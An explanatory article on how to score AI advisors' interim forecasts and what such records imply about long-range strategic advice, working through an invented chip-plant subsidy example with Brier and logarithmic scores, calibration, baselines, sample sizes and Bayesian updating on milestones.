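# Scoring AI advisors on interim forecasts: what a short-range record shows about long-range advice

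## How a forecast becomes a checkable part of strategic advice

An interim forecast gives the probability of an event that will be settled before anyone can know how a longer plan has turned out. People have made such forecasts for years in forecasting tournaments, which rank participants by the accuracy of their probabilities for many events. AI systems now make them too, chiefly language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore answer questions, argue for a policy and attach numbers to the argument. When a language model advises a government on a ten-year strategy, its interim forecasts are the part of the advice that people can check against events along the way. It is much harder to determine how far accurate interim forecasts justify trust in the ten-year judgment.

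Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often uses AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion on policy (Thanh Danh, *AI in government?*, 2025).

A leader loses little by ignoring a second opinion. She is in a worse position with a full recommendation whose result is ten years away and whose reasoning she cannot fully check. Waiting for results is a very slow way to learn whom to trust. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied how accuracy varies with a forecast's horizon, which is the time between making the forecast and its resolution, when someone settles whether the event happened. It pointed out that a person could make hundreds of ten-year predictions today and learn nothing from them for ten years. If she then drew the wrong lesson, she might need another ten years to find out.

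In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose forecasting tournaments on threats to human survival and describe the same difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about early indicators resolve quickly but their relevance is debatable, while the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve. Interim forecasts are an attempt to get some rigour and some relevance.

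### The chip-plant example

In an invented example, an AI advisor recommends at the start of 2027 that a government subsidise domestic chip plants to secure the country's chip supply by the end of 2036. The argument depends on plant economics and how a rival state is likely to behave, and the country's leader lacks the time and training to retrace it. She can still ask what it implies about the next few years. The advisor gives her three probabilities: 80% that the plants get their permits within a year, 30% that within two years the rival restricts exports of minerals needed to make chips, and 60% that production reaches a target yield (the share of chips that work) by 2029.

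Permits and yield directly affect the plan, because construction cannot start without permits and a plant that produces mostly defective chips cannot secure the chip supply. A restriction on minerals could count for or against the plan. It would cut off materials that the plan assumes will keep arriving, but it would also show that the rival is willing to use trade as a weapon, which is the reason for wanting domestic plants. Unless the advisor states beforehand which effect it considers larger, supporters and critics can both cite a restriction as evidence for their side.

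### What there is to score

All three events are milestones, meaning interim events that, by the advisor's own reasoning, should or should not happen on the way to the final outcome. A milestone is useful because of its link to that outcome, and the link can be strong or nearly absent. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two made-up conditional trees, diagrams that split on an early event and give the probability of later events on each branch. One tree splits on whether AI systems score above 70% on a software engineering test by 2030. The chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 is 45% if they do and 10% if they don't. The other splits on whether the Boston Red Sox win the World Series. The chance of such growth is 15% on both branches, so forecasting the Series well would not help anyone forecast growth.

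To measure the link before 2036, Karger and colleagues propose using a panel of superforecasters, people whom tournament organisers selected for their past accuracy, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. Each panellist gives the probability of the later outcome on each branch. The researchers then divide the gap between the two average answers by the typical disagreement within a branch and call the result the Evidence Ratio.

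A panel on the chip plants might put the chance of secure supply in 2036 at 65% if the plants meet the yield target and 30% if they miss it, but at 52% if the permits come within the year and 47% if they come late. If the panelists disagree by similar amounts on all four estimates, yield is by far the better milestone, because the gap between its two estimates is seven times as large. But the yield result won't be known until 2029, when much of the money may already be spent.

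The ratio measures what the panel believes, so if every panellist shares the same mistake about chip-making, a worthless milestone will look informative. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams of forecasters may reflect shared misconceptions, and that no one yet knows how fast the links between early indicators and distant outcomes fade.

Milestones can also overlap. In 2015, experts nominating early-warning signs of an AI upheaval in white-collar work were told to pick signs that correlate highly with the long-run outcome but little with one another. By that standard, "construction begins" would be a poor addition to the permit question, because counting both events would mostly count the same success for the plan twice.

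The leader can also ask the same advisor questions unrelated to chips, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting or whether a named bill will pass this session. The answers are no better as evidence about chip supply in 2036 than forecasts about the Red Sox, but a government could collect several hundred results in a year, while the chip strategy offers three results in three years. If the advisor is a language model, a new version, different instructions or access to a search engine can all change its answers, so a record belongs to the particular set-up that produced it.

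The leader can also check how the advisor's estimates of the final outcome change over time. Suppose the advisor puts the chance of secure supply by 2036 at 51% today, and the leader asks again every six months. Nobody can score these estimates against the outcome before 2036, but she can compare their changes with the news. If the advisor said in 2027 that hitting the yield target would raise its estimate to 65%, and the plants hit the target, an estimate still at 51% needs an explanation. There may be a good one, such as bad news from elsewhere.

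### From a score to a conclusion

People who cite a forecasting record to support a strategy often conflate two inferences. The inference from milestones is that the recommended plan is probably sound because the permits came and the yield is on target. The inference from a general record is that the advisor's view of 2036 deserves weight because the advisor has been accurate on several hundred questions.

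Rethink Priorities lists two ways to use short-term forecasts as tools for long-range forecasting. The first is to extrapolate from short-term forecasts that should correlate with the long-term question. Rethink Priorities says this partly replaces one problem with another, because someone then has to forecast which intermediate milestones predict the final outcome, and how well. The second is to assume that forecasters who are well calibrated in the short term (events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) will also do well in the long term. Rethink Priorities thinks this assumption is probably unavoidable to some extent, because most forecasters get few independent rounds of long-range forecasting in a lifetime.

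The same event can count against a plan and in favor of the advisor that recommended it. Suppose the permits do not come in 2027. That is bad news for the plan, whatever probability the advisor gave. If the advisor gave an 80% chance that they would come, the result also counts against its forecasting, though one miss at 80% proves little. If it gave 30%, it would have a better record even though the plan is in worse shape. An advisor could in principle earn an excellent score by forecasting that its own recommendation would fail at each milestone.

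Success on the milestones can mislead as well. A forecaster can be "right for the wrong reasons", as Karger and colleagues put it, and can also be wrong despite having a good theory. Perhaps the permits came through because the planning ministry waived its rules for every factory in an election year, which has no bearing on the economics of chips. The government also partly controls permits, so officials who know the programme's standing depends on that milestone can hurry the paperwork. The leader then learns less from the milestone than if nobody had been watching it.

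A recommendation is also a comparison. The advisor claims that subsidising plants is better than, say, stockpiling chips or signing a long contract with an ally, and a 51% chance of success could be good or bad depending on what the alternatives offer. The milestones only show what happens when the government subsidises the plants. Nobody will observe how the alternatives would have turned out, and Karger and colleagues accept that claims about untried policies of this kind can never resolve objectively. A full set of successes would therefore be much stronger evidence that the plants are working than that they were the best use of the money.

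The inference from a general record avoids some of this because it depends on the advisor's skill carrying over, rather than on a link between any one question and 2036. Rethink Priorities points to some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, and treats that as a reason to expect good short-term forecasters to be good over the long term too. That is only a starting point, and direct evidence is thin. Of the 47,548 predictions that Rethink Priorities extracted from the forecasting website PredictionBook, only 1,369 had horizons longer than five years.

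Long-range forecasts on different topics are also correlated, because economic growth, the pace of technology and the state of international relations affect many of them at once. Rethink Priorities, for example, expects that the pandemic upset many predictions made in 2015 across a range of topics. A hundred ten-year forecasts may therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

Interim forecasts also have a more modest use that depends less on either inference. Karger and colleagues expect the most valuable contributors to long-range exercises to be people who update well over short ranges, and so guide timely, smaller adjustments of policy, more than visionaries. If the leader pays the subsidy in instalments, a good forecast of the 2029 yield helps her decide about the next instalment, even if she can infer little from it about 2036.

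### What makes a question checkable

Forecasts can be scored only if their questions are checkable. A checkable question has a dated event, a stated source for determining whether the event happened, and a probability that someone recorded beforehand.

Strategic advice often contains sentences like "tensions will probably rise", which let the advisor claim success after almost any course of events. The event is not defined, so a recalled ambassador, a new tariff or a collision at sea could each count as rising tension. The sentence gives no date, so a quiet year would not prove it wrong. It also names no source for judging the outcome, so the judgment falls to whoever reads the newspapers afterwards, quite possibly the advisor. And "probably" could mean 55% or 90%, which should earn very different scores.

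The mineral question is what a usable replacement looks like. Here are the three chip-plant forecasts in checkable form:

| Event | Deadline | Source that settles it | Probability on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plants in the programme hold construction permits | 31 December 2027 | The planning authority's public register | 80% |
| The rival bans exports of gallium or germanium (two materials that chip-makers use), or requires a licence for them | 31 December 2028 | The rival's official gazette | 30% |
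| The lead plant meets its target yield, averaged over three months | 31 December 2029 | An independent auditor's report | 60% |

Most of the detail is meant to prevent specific disputes. "By 2029" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The company that receives the subsidy would be a bad source for its own yield. Mentioning licences settles in advance whether a half-measure counts, but makes the question somewhat less relevant, because a licence rule that never stops a shipment would resolve it as "yes" without harming the plants.

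Forecasting websites differ in how strictly they handle questions. PredictionBook let anyone judge a question and did not demand stringent criteria. Metaculus, a later site, requires a short text with the context and resolution criteria, and its moderators or administrators resolve the questions. According to a comparison that Rethink Priorities quotes, Metaculus has fewer questions than PredictionBook as a result, but more predictions on each.

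The date when an advisor gives a probability matters as much as the deadline. An 80% probability for the permits, given in January 2027, is a forecast with a horizon of a year. The same figure given in December, after the planning authority has published its drafts, is a much easier forecast, and a record that mixes the two will overstate the advisor's skill. An official can also ask a language model the same question twenty times in an afternoon and may get a range of answers. Somebody has to decide before the event which answer counts, or that the average does, because otherwise the official can pick the best one later.

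The leader may also reject the advice or adopt only part of it. The yield question makes sense only if the government builds the plants, so it is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if another event happens or someone takes some action. The record should state the condition and what happens if it isn't met, for example that the question lapses if parliament has not approved the full subsidy by June 2027. Writing the condition down makes it harder to excuse a failed forecast by saying it would have been right if officials had carried out the policy properly, a familiar defence that Karger and colleagues mention.

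Finally, a probability is hard to judge without the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. If four out of five comparable factories in the country got permits within a year, the advisor's 80% shows knowledge of the usual figure but no particular insight into this plan. Base rates can also be far from 50%. According to an analysis that Rethink Priorities cites, a forecaster who knew nothing about a yes-or-no question on Metaculus in late 2019 should have started from about 29% for "yes". If the advisor had given 95% for the permits against a base rate of 80%, the leader could have asked it what set these plants apart from other factories, and she might well have been able to check the answer herself.

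## Measuring the quality of a record of probabilities

At the end of 2027 the planning authority's register will show whether the chip plants have their permits, and the leader can then score the advisor's 80%. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The advisor scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the plants have their permits and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if they don't. Lower scores are better, and a record's score is the average over its questions. An advisor that answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, whatever happens.

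Published Brier scores do not all use the same scale. Some researchers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), for instance, describes a competition in which the worst possible score was 2.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the advisor gave to what actually happened. If the permits came, that is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If they didn't, the advisor had given 20% to what happened, and the score is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Lower is again better, although some authors reverse the sign. The two scores differ most near certainty:

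| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The Brier score of a single question cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. An advisor that gives a 100% probability to something that doesn't happen gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no number of later successes can offset.

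### Why the advisor should state what it believes

Suppose the advisor believes that an event has probability p and states q. It expects the event to happen with probability p, for a Brier score of (1−q)², and not to happen with probability 1−p, for a score of q². Its expected score is therefore

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q−p)² + p(1−p).

The last term does not depend on what the advisor states. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the advisor states its actual belief. Stating any other probability raises the expected score by (q−p)². A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, meaning that only the advisor's actual belief achieves the best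 expected score. The expected logarithmic score is −p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q), and its slope in q is zero only at q = p.

The plain gap between the probability and the result, without the squaring, looks like a reasonable score but fails this test. Its expected value is p(1−q) + (1−p)q, which equals p + q(1−2p). This is linear in q, so stating either 0 or 1 always gives the best expected score. An advisor that believes the yield target has a 60% chance expects a gap of 0.48 if it says so and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration would raise its expected score from 0.24 to 0.40.

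In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced a "Brier Index" for ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. The index converts the square root of the average Brier score to a scale from 0 to 100%, on which answering 50% to every question earns 50%. They at first wrongly claimed that the index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Two readers objected, and the institute published a correction in March 2026. On a single question, the square root cancels the squaring, so the score depends on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. In the institute's example with ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected score was already very close to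 the honest one.

### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

An average Brier score of 0.19 could come from an advisor with poor judgment and easy questions or from one with good judgment and hard questions. In 1973 Murphy split the score into parts that help tell them apart, the first such split of any score according to *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023):

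Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

Take an invented record of twenty forecasts, in which eight of the twenty events happened, a base rate of 40%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Squared gap, stated to observed | Squared gap, observed to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.04 | 0 |
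| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |

Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the base rate times its complement, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and is largest when the base rate is 0.5. Calibration error is the average of the fifth column, with each row weighted by its number of forecasts. Only the 60% row contributes, giving 0.01. Discrimination is the same weighted average of the last column, (5 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.04) / 20 = 0.06. The Brier score is therefore 0.24 − 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.19, which matches the average of the twenty individual scores.

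Suppose a second advisor answers 40% to all twenty questions. Its calibration is perfect, because 40% of the events happened. But it did not distinguish between any of the events, so its discrimination is zero and its Brier score is 0.24, equal to the uncertainty. It would be useless to a leader who wants to know which projects will run into trouble. *Calibeating* (2022) describes two rain forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of expertise, and in theory a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass calibration tests.

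Poor calibration still matters to anyone who uses the probabilities. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a forecaster can score well by separating likely events from unlikely ones, yet still be overconfident. Suppose an advisor says 99% for half its events and 1% for the other half, and these happen 85% and 15% of the time. Its Brier score is about 0.147, much better than the 0.19 above. But a government that skipped insurance because the advisor put the risk of a loss at 1% would face a 15% risk.

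Overconfidence of this kind is easy to see on a calibration curve, which plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. An overconfident forecaster's curve is flatter than the diagonal that perfect calibration gives, because events it thinks nearly certain happen less often than it predicts, and events it thinks nearly impossible happen more often. If the pattern is stable, the government can correct for it by reading "99%" as "85%". It can't correct for poor discrimination this way, because an advisor that gives the same number to likely and unlikely events hasn't supplied the information needed to separate them.

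Calibration is hard to judge from a small record. In the table, two of the five events given 60% happened, while perfect calibration would suggest three. If the true chance of each was exactly 60%, luck alone would produce a squared gap of 0.048 on average (0.6 × 0.4 / 5). The actual squared gap was 0.04, so the row shows no sign of bad calibration. When forecasters use many different percentages, the analyst also has to group the percentages, for instance by treating 57% and 62% as 60%. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* lists this need for grouping among the drawbacks of Murphy's method, along with biased estimates of the parts.

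Murphy's discrimination term measures how far the observed frequencies differ between groups but ignores the direction of the difference. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't gets the highest possible discrimination. That forecaster's calibration error and Brier score are both 1, so anyone who reads all the parts together would see that the forecasts are bad.

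*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score, including the logarithmic score, splits in the same way as the Brier score.

### Baselines and question difficulty

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The advisor's twenty forecasts scored 0.19, and forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.24, so the advisor's score was about 21% lower (1 − 0.19/0.24). Meteorologists call this proportion a skill score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the baseline and negative for worse ones. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from reporting probabilities that differ from one's own shrinks as the number of independent questions grows.

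The 40% base rate in this comparison is also a little unfair to the advisor, because nobody could have known it until all twenty questions had resolved. A fairer baseline uses only information available on the day of the forecast, which for many questions means assuming no change. If the central bank's interest rate is 3.5% and has rarely moved by more than a quarter of a point in six months, the baseline should give "above 3% in June" a high probability. Where a quantity has been moving steadily, as the yield of a new plant often does, a better baseline extends the trend and uses the size of past deviations to set the probability. An advisor that cannot beat these baselines may still be right about the future, but the leader could have done as well with a spreadsheet.

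Market prices are a tougher standard because they combine the information of many people who lose money when they are wrong. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price. An advisor can also copy a price, so a good score on questions with a public market may reflect only access to the market. The date of the price also matters. ForecastBench showed forecasters a price that was ten days old when their answers were due, but measured question difficulty by the price on the due date. Where Dominus could compare the two, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077.

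Two advisors are harder to compare when they have answered different questions. Suppose one scored 0.09 on easy questions, where the market's Brier score averaged 0.10, and the other scored 0.19 on hard questions, where the market's averaged 0.22. On raw scores, the first looks twice as good. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts each question's difficulty (here, the market's score) and adds back the average difficulty of all questions. If that average is 0.16, the first advisor gets 0.15 and the second 0.13, so the order reverses. The adjustment keeps the score proper, since the advisor's own answer should not affect the amount subtracted.

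ForecastBench can use the market's own error to estimate the difficulty of a market question. For questions without a market, it fits a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every question and the skill of every forecaster together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler method, which subtracts the average score of all the systems that answered the question. The result then depends on which other systems took part, and an advisor can score very well just because the others were weak.

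These adjustments work reasonably well, but they do not make different questions fully equivalent. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, against 0.64 for the raw Brier score. Dominus also found that when the market's Brier score on a question was higher by 0.10, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's full error therefore makes forecasters look better than they are if they mostly answer questions on which the market does badly. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that such comparisons are extrapolated rather than head-to-head. A government can avoid these problems if it can put the same questions to both advisors on the same day.

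### How many questions a comparison needs

Even when two advisors answer the same questions, the worse one can score better by luck. The number of questions needed to identify the better advisor depends on the size of the gap in skill and on how much the difference between their scores varies from question to question.

Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap between superforecasters and the best language models on ForecastBench at 0.017 Brier points. Assume that the difference in score between two such forecasters has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.15 per question. A tester who accepts a one-in-twenty risk of seeing a gap where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, needs

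n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.017)² ≈ 610 independent questions.

The 1.96 comes from the one-in-twenty risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. Three hundred questions would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.024. The three chip-plant milestones would be enough to detect only a gap of about 0.24 or more, and the formula understates the gap needed in samples that small. A gap of 0.24 is nearly the whole difference in score between perfect foresight and answering 50% to every question.

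The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption, and it matters a lot. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating with one another, and scored the forecasts with the logarithmic score. When the models had the same information, deliberation improved the score by 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.117, and the improvement was statistically significant. The improvement was similar, at 0.022, when each model had different information, but the standard deviation was 0.237 and the result could easily have been due to chance. The second test could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.047 or more.

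Forecasting tournaments often have far fewer questions than this. In a simulation with known true probabilities, *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* found that a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time with 100 questions.

The danger of mistaking luck for skill grows when a government tries many advisors and keeps the one with the best record. Metaculus, in describing the method of its 2024 tournament for AI forecasters, compares this to tossing 100 fair coins five times each. About three will land heads every time, and it would be a mistake to conclude that they are biased. Metaculus therefore selected a team of top bots using one set of questions and tested it on another.

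All of these figures assume that the questions are independent. Metaculus gives the example of fifteen questions on whether particular countries would confirm cases of a new strain of mpox. If the strain spreads, many of them resolve as "yes" together, and a forecaster who correctly predicted the spread gets credit many times for one judgment. If the answers always matched, the fifteen questions would provide only as much evidence as one question.

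Statisticians adjust for related questions by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related questions and ρ is the correlation within it. When two advisors are compared, ρ is the correlation between the differences in their scores. If 610 questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so they are equivalent to about 218 independent questions. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the equivalent number when groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in language models' judgments, had 8,387 observations in groups averaging 133, and a correlation of 0.066 made them equivalent to about 870.

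When one influence affects every question, the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this limit for people's ratings of AI answers, but the arithmetic is the same for forecasts. If a war or a pandemic linked all of an advisor's questions with a correlation of only 0.01, the limit would be 100, so the record could never be equivalent to 610 independent questions, however many the government added.

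In practice nobody knows the correlations, so Metaculus assigned weights by rule. In a group of N logically related questions, each counts for log₂(N+1)/(N+1). Three related questions together count as one and a half, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. Metaculus admits that the weights are partly a matter of taste. When it applied them, one bot fell from 18th place to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

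### Rare disasters

Some of the most important probabilities in strategic advice are very small. Suppose the advisor puts the chance that the rival blockades the country's ports this year at 1%, and the true rate is 0.1%. The advisor has exaggerated the danger tenfold, which could lead the government to spend far too much on stockpiles. By the formula for misstatement, (q−p)², the error worsens the advisor's Brier score by 0.009², or 0.000081, on average. That is about a two-hundredth of the 0.017 gap that took 610 questions to detect. Saying 50.9% about an even chance would worsen the score by the same amount, though that mistake would affect hardly any decision.

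Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% carries the same expected penalty as the opposite error, 0.000081, and might leave the country without stockpiles if the blockade happens.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how the Brier score can distort rankings. A test might have 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions scores about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the even-odds questions, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The second forecaster's overall score is about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better, but a government worried about disasters would much rather employ the first.

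The logarithmic score does better here. Stating 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the average score by 0.0067, about forty times as much as stating 50.9% for an even chance. Stating 0.1% when the true probability is 1% worsens it by 0.0141, so the logarithmic score also penalises understating the risk about twice as heavily as overstating it. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on work by Schervish, give a deeper reason for the difference between the two scores. Every decision about a precaution has a threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth taking. Using the Brier score is equivalent to judging the advisor on decisions at every possible threshold, weighted equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1−t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 200 at 0.5%. Precautions against disasters have low thresholds because the loss they prevent is so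 large.

But no score can make up for events that have not happened. Suppose 100 independent disasters each have a true chance of 1%. There is a 37% chance that none occurs, and then an advisor that said 0.1% every time beats one that correctly said 1%, on either score. Several hundred such questions would usually be enough to tell which advisor is better. A country does not have several hundred independent chances of a blockade, so the leader has to judge a stated probability of one mainly by the reasons and base rates behind it.

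### How the record itself can mislead

All of this arithmetic depends on the list of questions and answers, so whoever compiles the list can change an advisor's score even if the advisor's judgment stays the same.

The simplest way to distort an advisor's score is to choose the questions. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets an average Brier score of 0.25 on even-odds questions and 0.0475 on events that are 95% likely, so an advisor that picks its own questions can look excellent by sticking to near-certainties. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) ranked human forecasters who had been free to choose their questions, so it compared each person with others who had answered the same question rather than comparing raw scores. An official who wants the advisor to look good or bad can bias the selection just as easily, so it is better for someone with no stake in the result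 to set the questions.

Skipped questions have a similar effect. One bot in the Metaculus tournament gave the song "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award that it went on to win. The typical bot gave it 62%. The first bot ranked 40th among the bots but first in the comparison with professional human forecasters, partly because the professionals had not been asked about the award. Scores also depend on how the organiser fills gaps. ForecastBench, as Dominus describes it, enters 50% for a missing answer, which brings a penalty of 0.25 whatever the outcome. The competition in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* filled the days before a person's first forecast with the median score of the other forecasters. That is fairer to people who arrive late, but it lets a weak forecaster get an average score by waiting.

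Misjudging ambiguous results can hide a small difference in skill. If the advisor gave 95% to an event that happened, and a judge wrongly records that it didn't, the advisor's score on that question rises from 0.0025 to 0.9025. Four such errors in 200 questions raise its average by 0.018, more than the gap between superforecasters and the best language models at the start of 2026. Dropping every disputed question may also bias the score, because whoever decides what counts as disputed may find more to dispute in the advisor's failures.

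The timing of resolutions can bias scores, which is a particular problem when judging long-range advice. A question such as "Will X happen before 2034?" can resolve as "yes" at any time but as "no" only at the end. Metaculus gives the example of 100 ten-year questions, each with a 20% chance of "yes" spread evenly over the decade. After a year, about two have resolved, both as "yes". A perfect forecaster who said 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, while an optimist who said 50% has 0.25 and is likely to stay ahead until the final year. Metaculus therefore leaves out early results until the scheduled date. Short questions also finish first, so the early part of any record is most informative about the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment observes of ForecastBench.

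A late update can improve a score without any foresight, and how much it does so depends on which answers count. Suppose one advisor gives the permits 50% from January to November and moves to 99% in December, once the planning drafts are out. Another says 80% all year. If the permits come and only the last answer counts, the first advisor scores 0.0001 and the second 0.04. If scores are averaged over every day of the year, as in the *Hybrid Forecasting* competition, the first advisor gets about 0.23 and the second still gets 0.04. Metaculus closed each question after 24 hours, so that all the bots answered at nearly the same time. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared each forecast with the median of the preceding eleven from other people, which gives little credit for news that everyone has already read. A leader with a single advisor can't make that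 comparison, but she can ask for answers on fixed dates and score those given a year before the deadline separately from those given a month before.

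## What resolved forecasts imply about the final outcome, in theory

Suppose the government has avoided these problems. A neutral official set the questions, the advisor answered on fixed dates and stated what it believed, and several forecasts have now resolved. The leader wants to know how much the results should change her view of the chip strategy. For the milestones, probability theory gives an exact answer once she supplies a few inputs. For the general record, the answer is rougher and depends heavily on one number that nobody knows well.

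### Updating on a milestone

The advisor's recommendation rests on a theory, say that domestic plants will reach competitive yields once they are large enough. A rival theory holds that good yields take decades of experience, which a subsidy can't buy. The leader starts with 50% on each. Under the advisor's theory a certain milestone has an 80% chance of happening, and under the rival theory it has a 70% chance. If it happens, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts her new belief in the advisor's theory at

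(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53.

The success raises the leader's confidence in the theory by three points, from 50% to about 53%. If the milestone had only a 20% chance under the rival theory, the same success would raise her confidence to 80%. The two cases differ in their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. The ratio is 1.14 in the first case and 4 in the second. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio, so five successes at 1.14 multiply them by 1.95 and raise her confidence from 50% to about 66%.

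That figure assumes the five milestones are independent under each theory. If one cause, such as a ministry's haste, produced all five, they count as a single success and she should stay at 53%. The result also depends on the starting probability, so a leader who began at 10% would reach only 31% after the stronger milestone.

| Chance of the milestone if the advisor's theory is right | Chance if the rival theory is right | Belief after a success | Belief after a miss |
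|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 99% | 70% | 59% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, success is likely under both theories, so one miss cancels out about three successes. Yet even if the advisor's theory is correct and each milestone has an 80% chance of success, the chance of at least one miss in five is 67%. After four successes and one miss, the leader would be 53% sure of the theory, the same as after a single success. If the theory is true, she would need about 115 independent milestones like these, on average, to become 95% sure of it, compared with about four like those in the second row.

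The third row shows an event that the advisor's theory practically requires. Forecasting it correctly adds little support for the theory, but a wrong forecast nearly refutes it, so a sceptic should ask the advisor for milestones of this type.

### Good scores that carry no evidence

The leader can't do any of these calculations with the advisor's forecast alone. Suppose the advisor, like the leader, gives the two theories even odds. It should then forecast 75% for the milestone in the top row, the average of 80% and 70%. It should also forecast 75% for a milestone that is certain under its own theory and has a 50% chance under the rival, and for one that has a 75% chance under both. A success earns the same good Brier score, 0.0625, in all three cases. But it raises the leader's probability for the advisor's theory from 50% to 53% in the first case and to 67% in the second, and leaves it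 at 50% in the third, so the leader learns nothing about the strategy from the third success.

For the milestone that is 80% likely under one theory and 20% likely under the other, an advisor that considers the theories equally likely should forecast 50%. It therefore gets the same score as an advisor with no knowledge. A government that picked milestones its advisor could score well on would tend to pick uninformative ones.

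The remedy is to ask for two probabilities per milestone, one assuming that the strategy eventually succeeds and one assuming that it fails. Tereick, in *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, describes these using two terms from statistical testing, sensitivity and specificity. A milestone's sensitivity is the chance that it happens if the long-run event will happen, and its specificity is the chance that it does not happen if the long-run event will not. Both are 100% for a perfect milestone, so forecasting it would in effect be forecasting the outcome.

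It is easy to write a question with near-perfect sensitivity or specificity if the other can be low. For example, "Will the country's chip supply be fully secure by 2029?" has a specificity close to 100%, because a strategy that is going to fail is very unlikely to have succeeded seven years early. But a "yes" is also very unlikely for a strategy that is on course, so the question will almost certainly resolve "no" and the leader will learn very little from the answer.

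Tereick suggests that specialists write the milestone questions and that forecasters estimate the chance of the milestone and the chance of the final outcome with and without it. These three numbers determine the milestone's sensitivity and specificity as a test of the final outcome. On the earlier chip-plant figures (60%, 65% and 30%), the yield target has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 57%. For the permits, the figures are 82% and 22%. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% for any milestone unconnected to the outcome. The permits' total is 104%, so they are almost useless as a test of the strategy.

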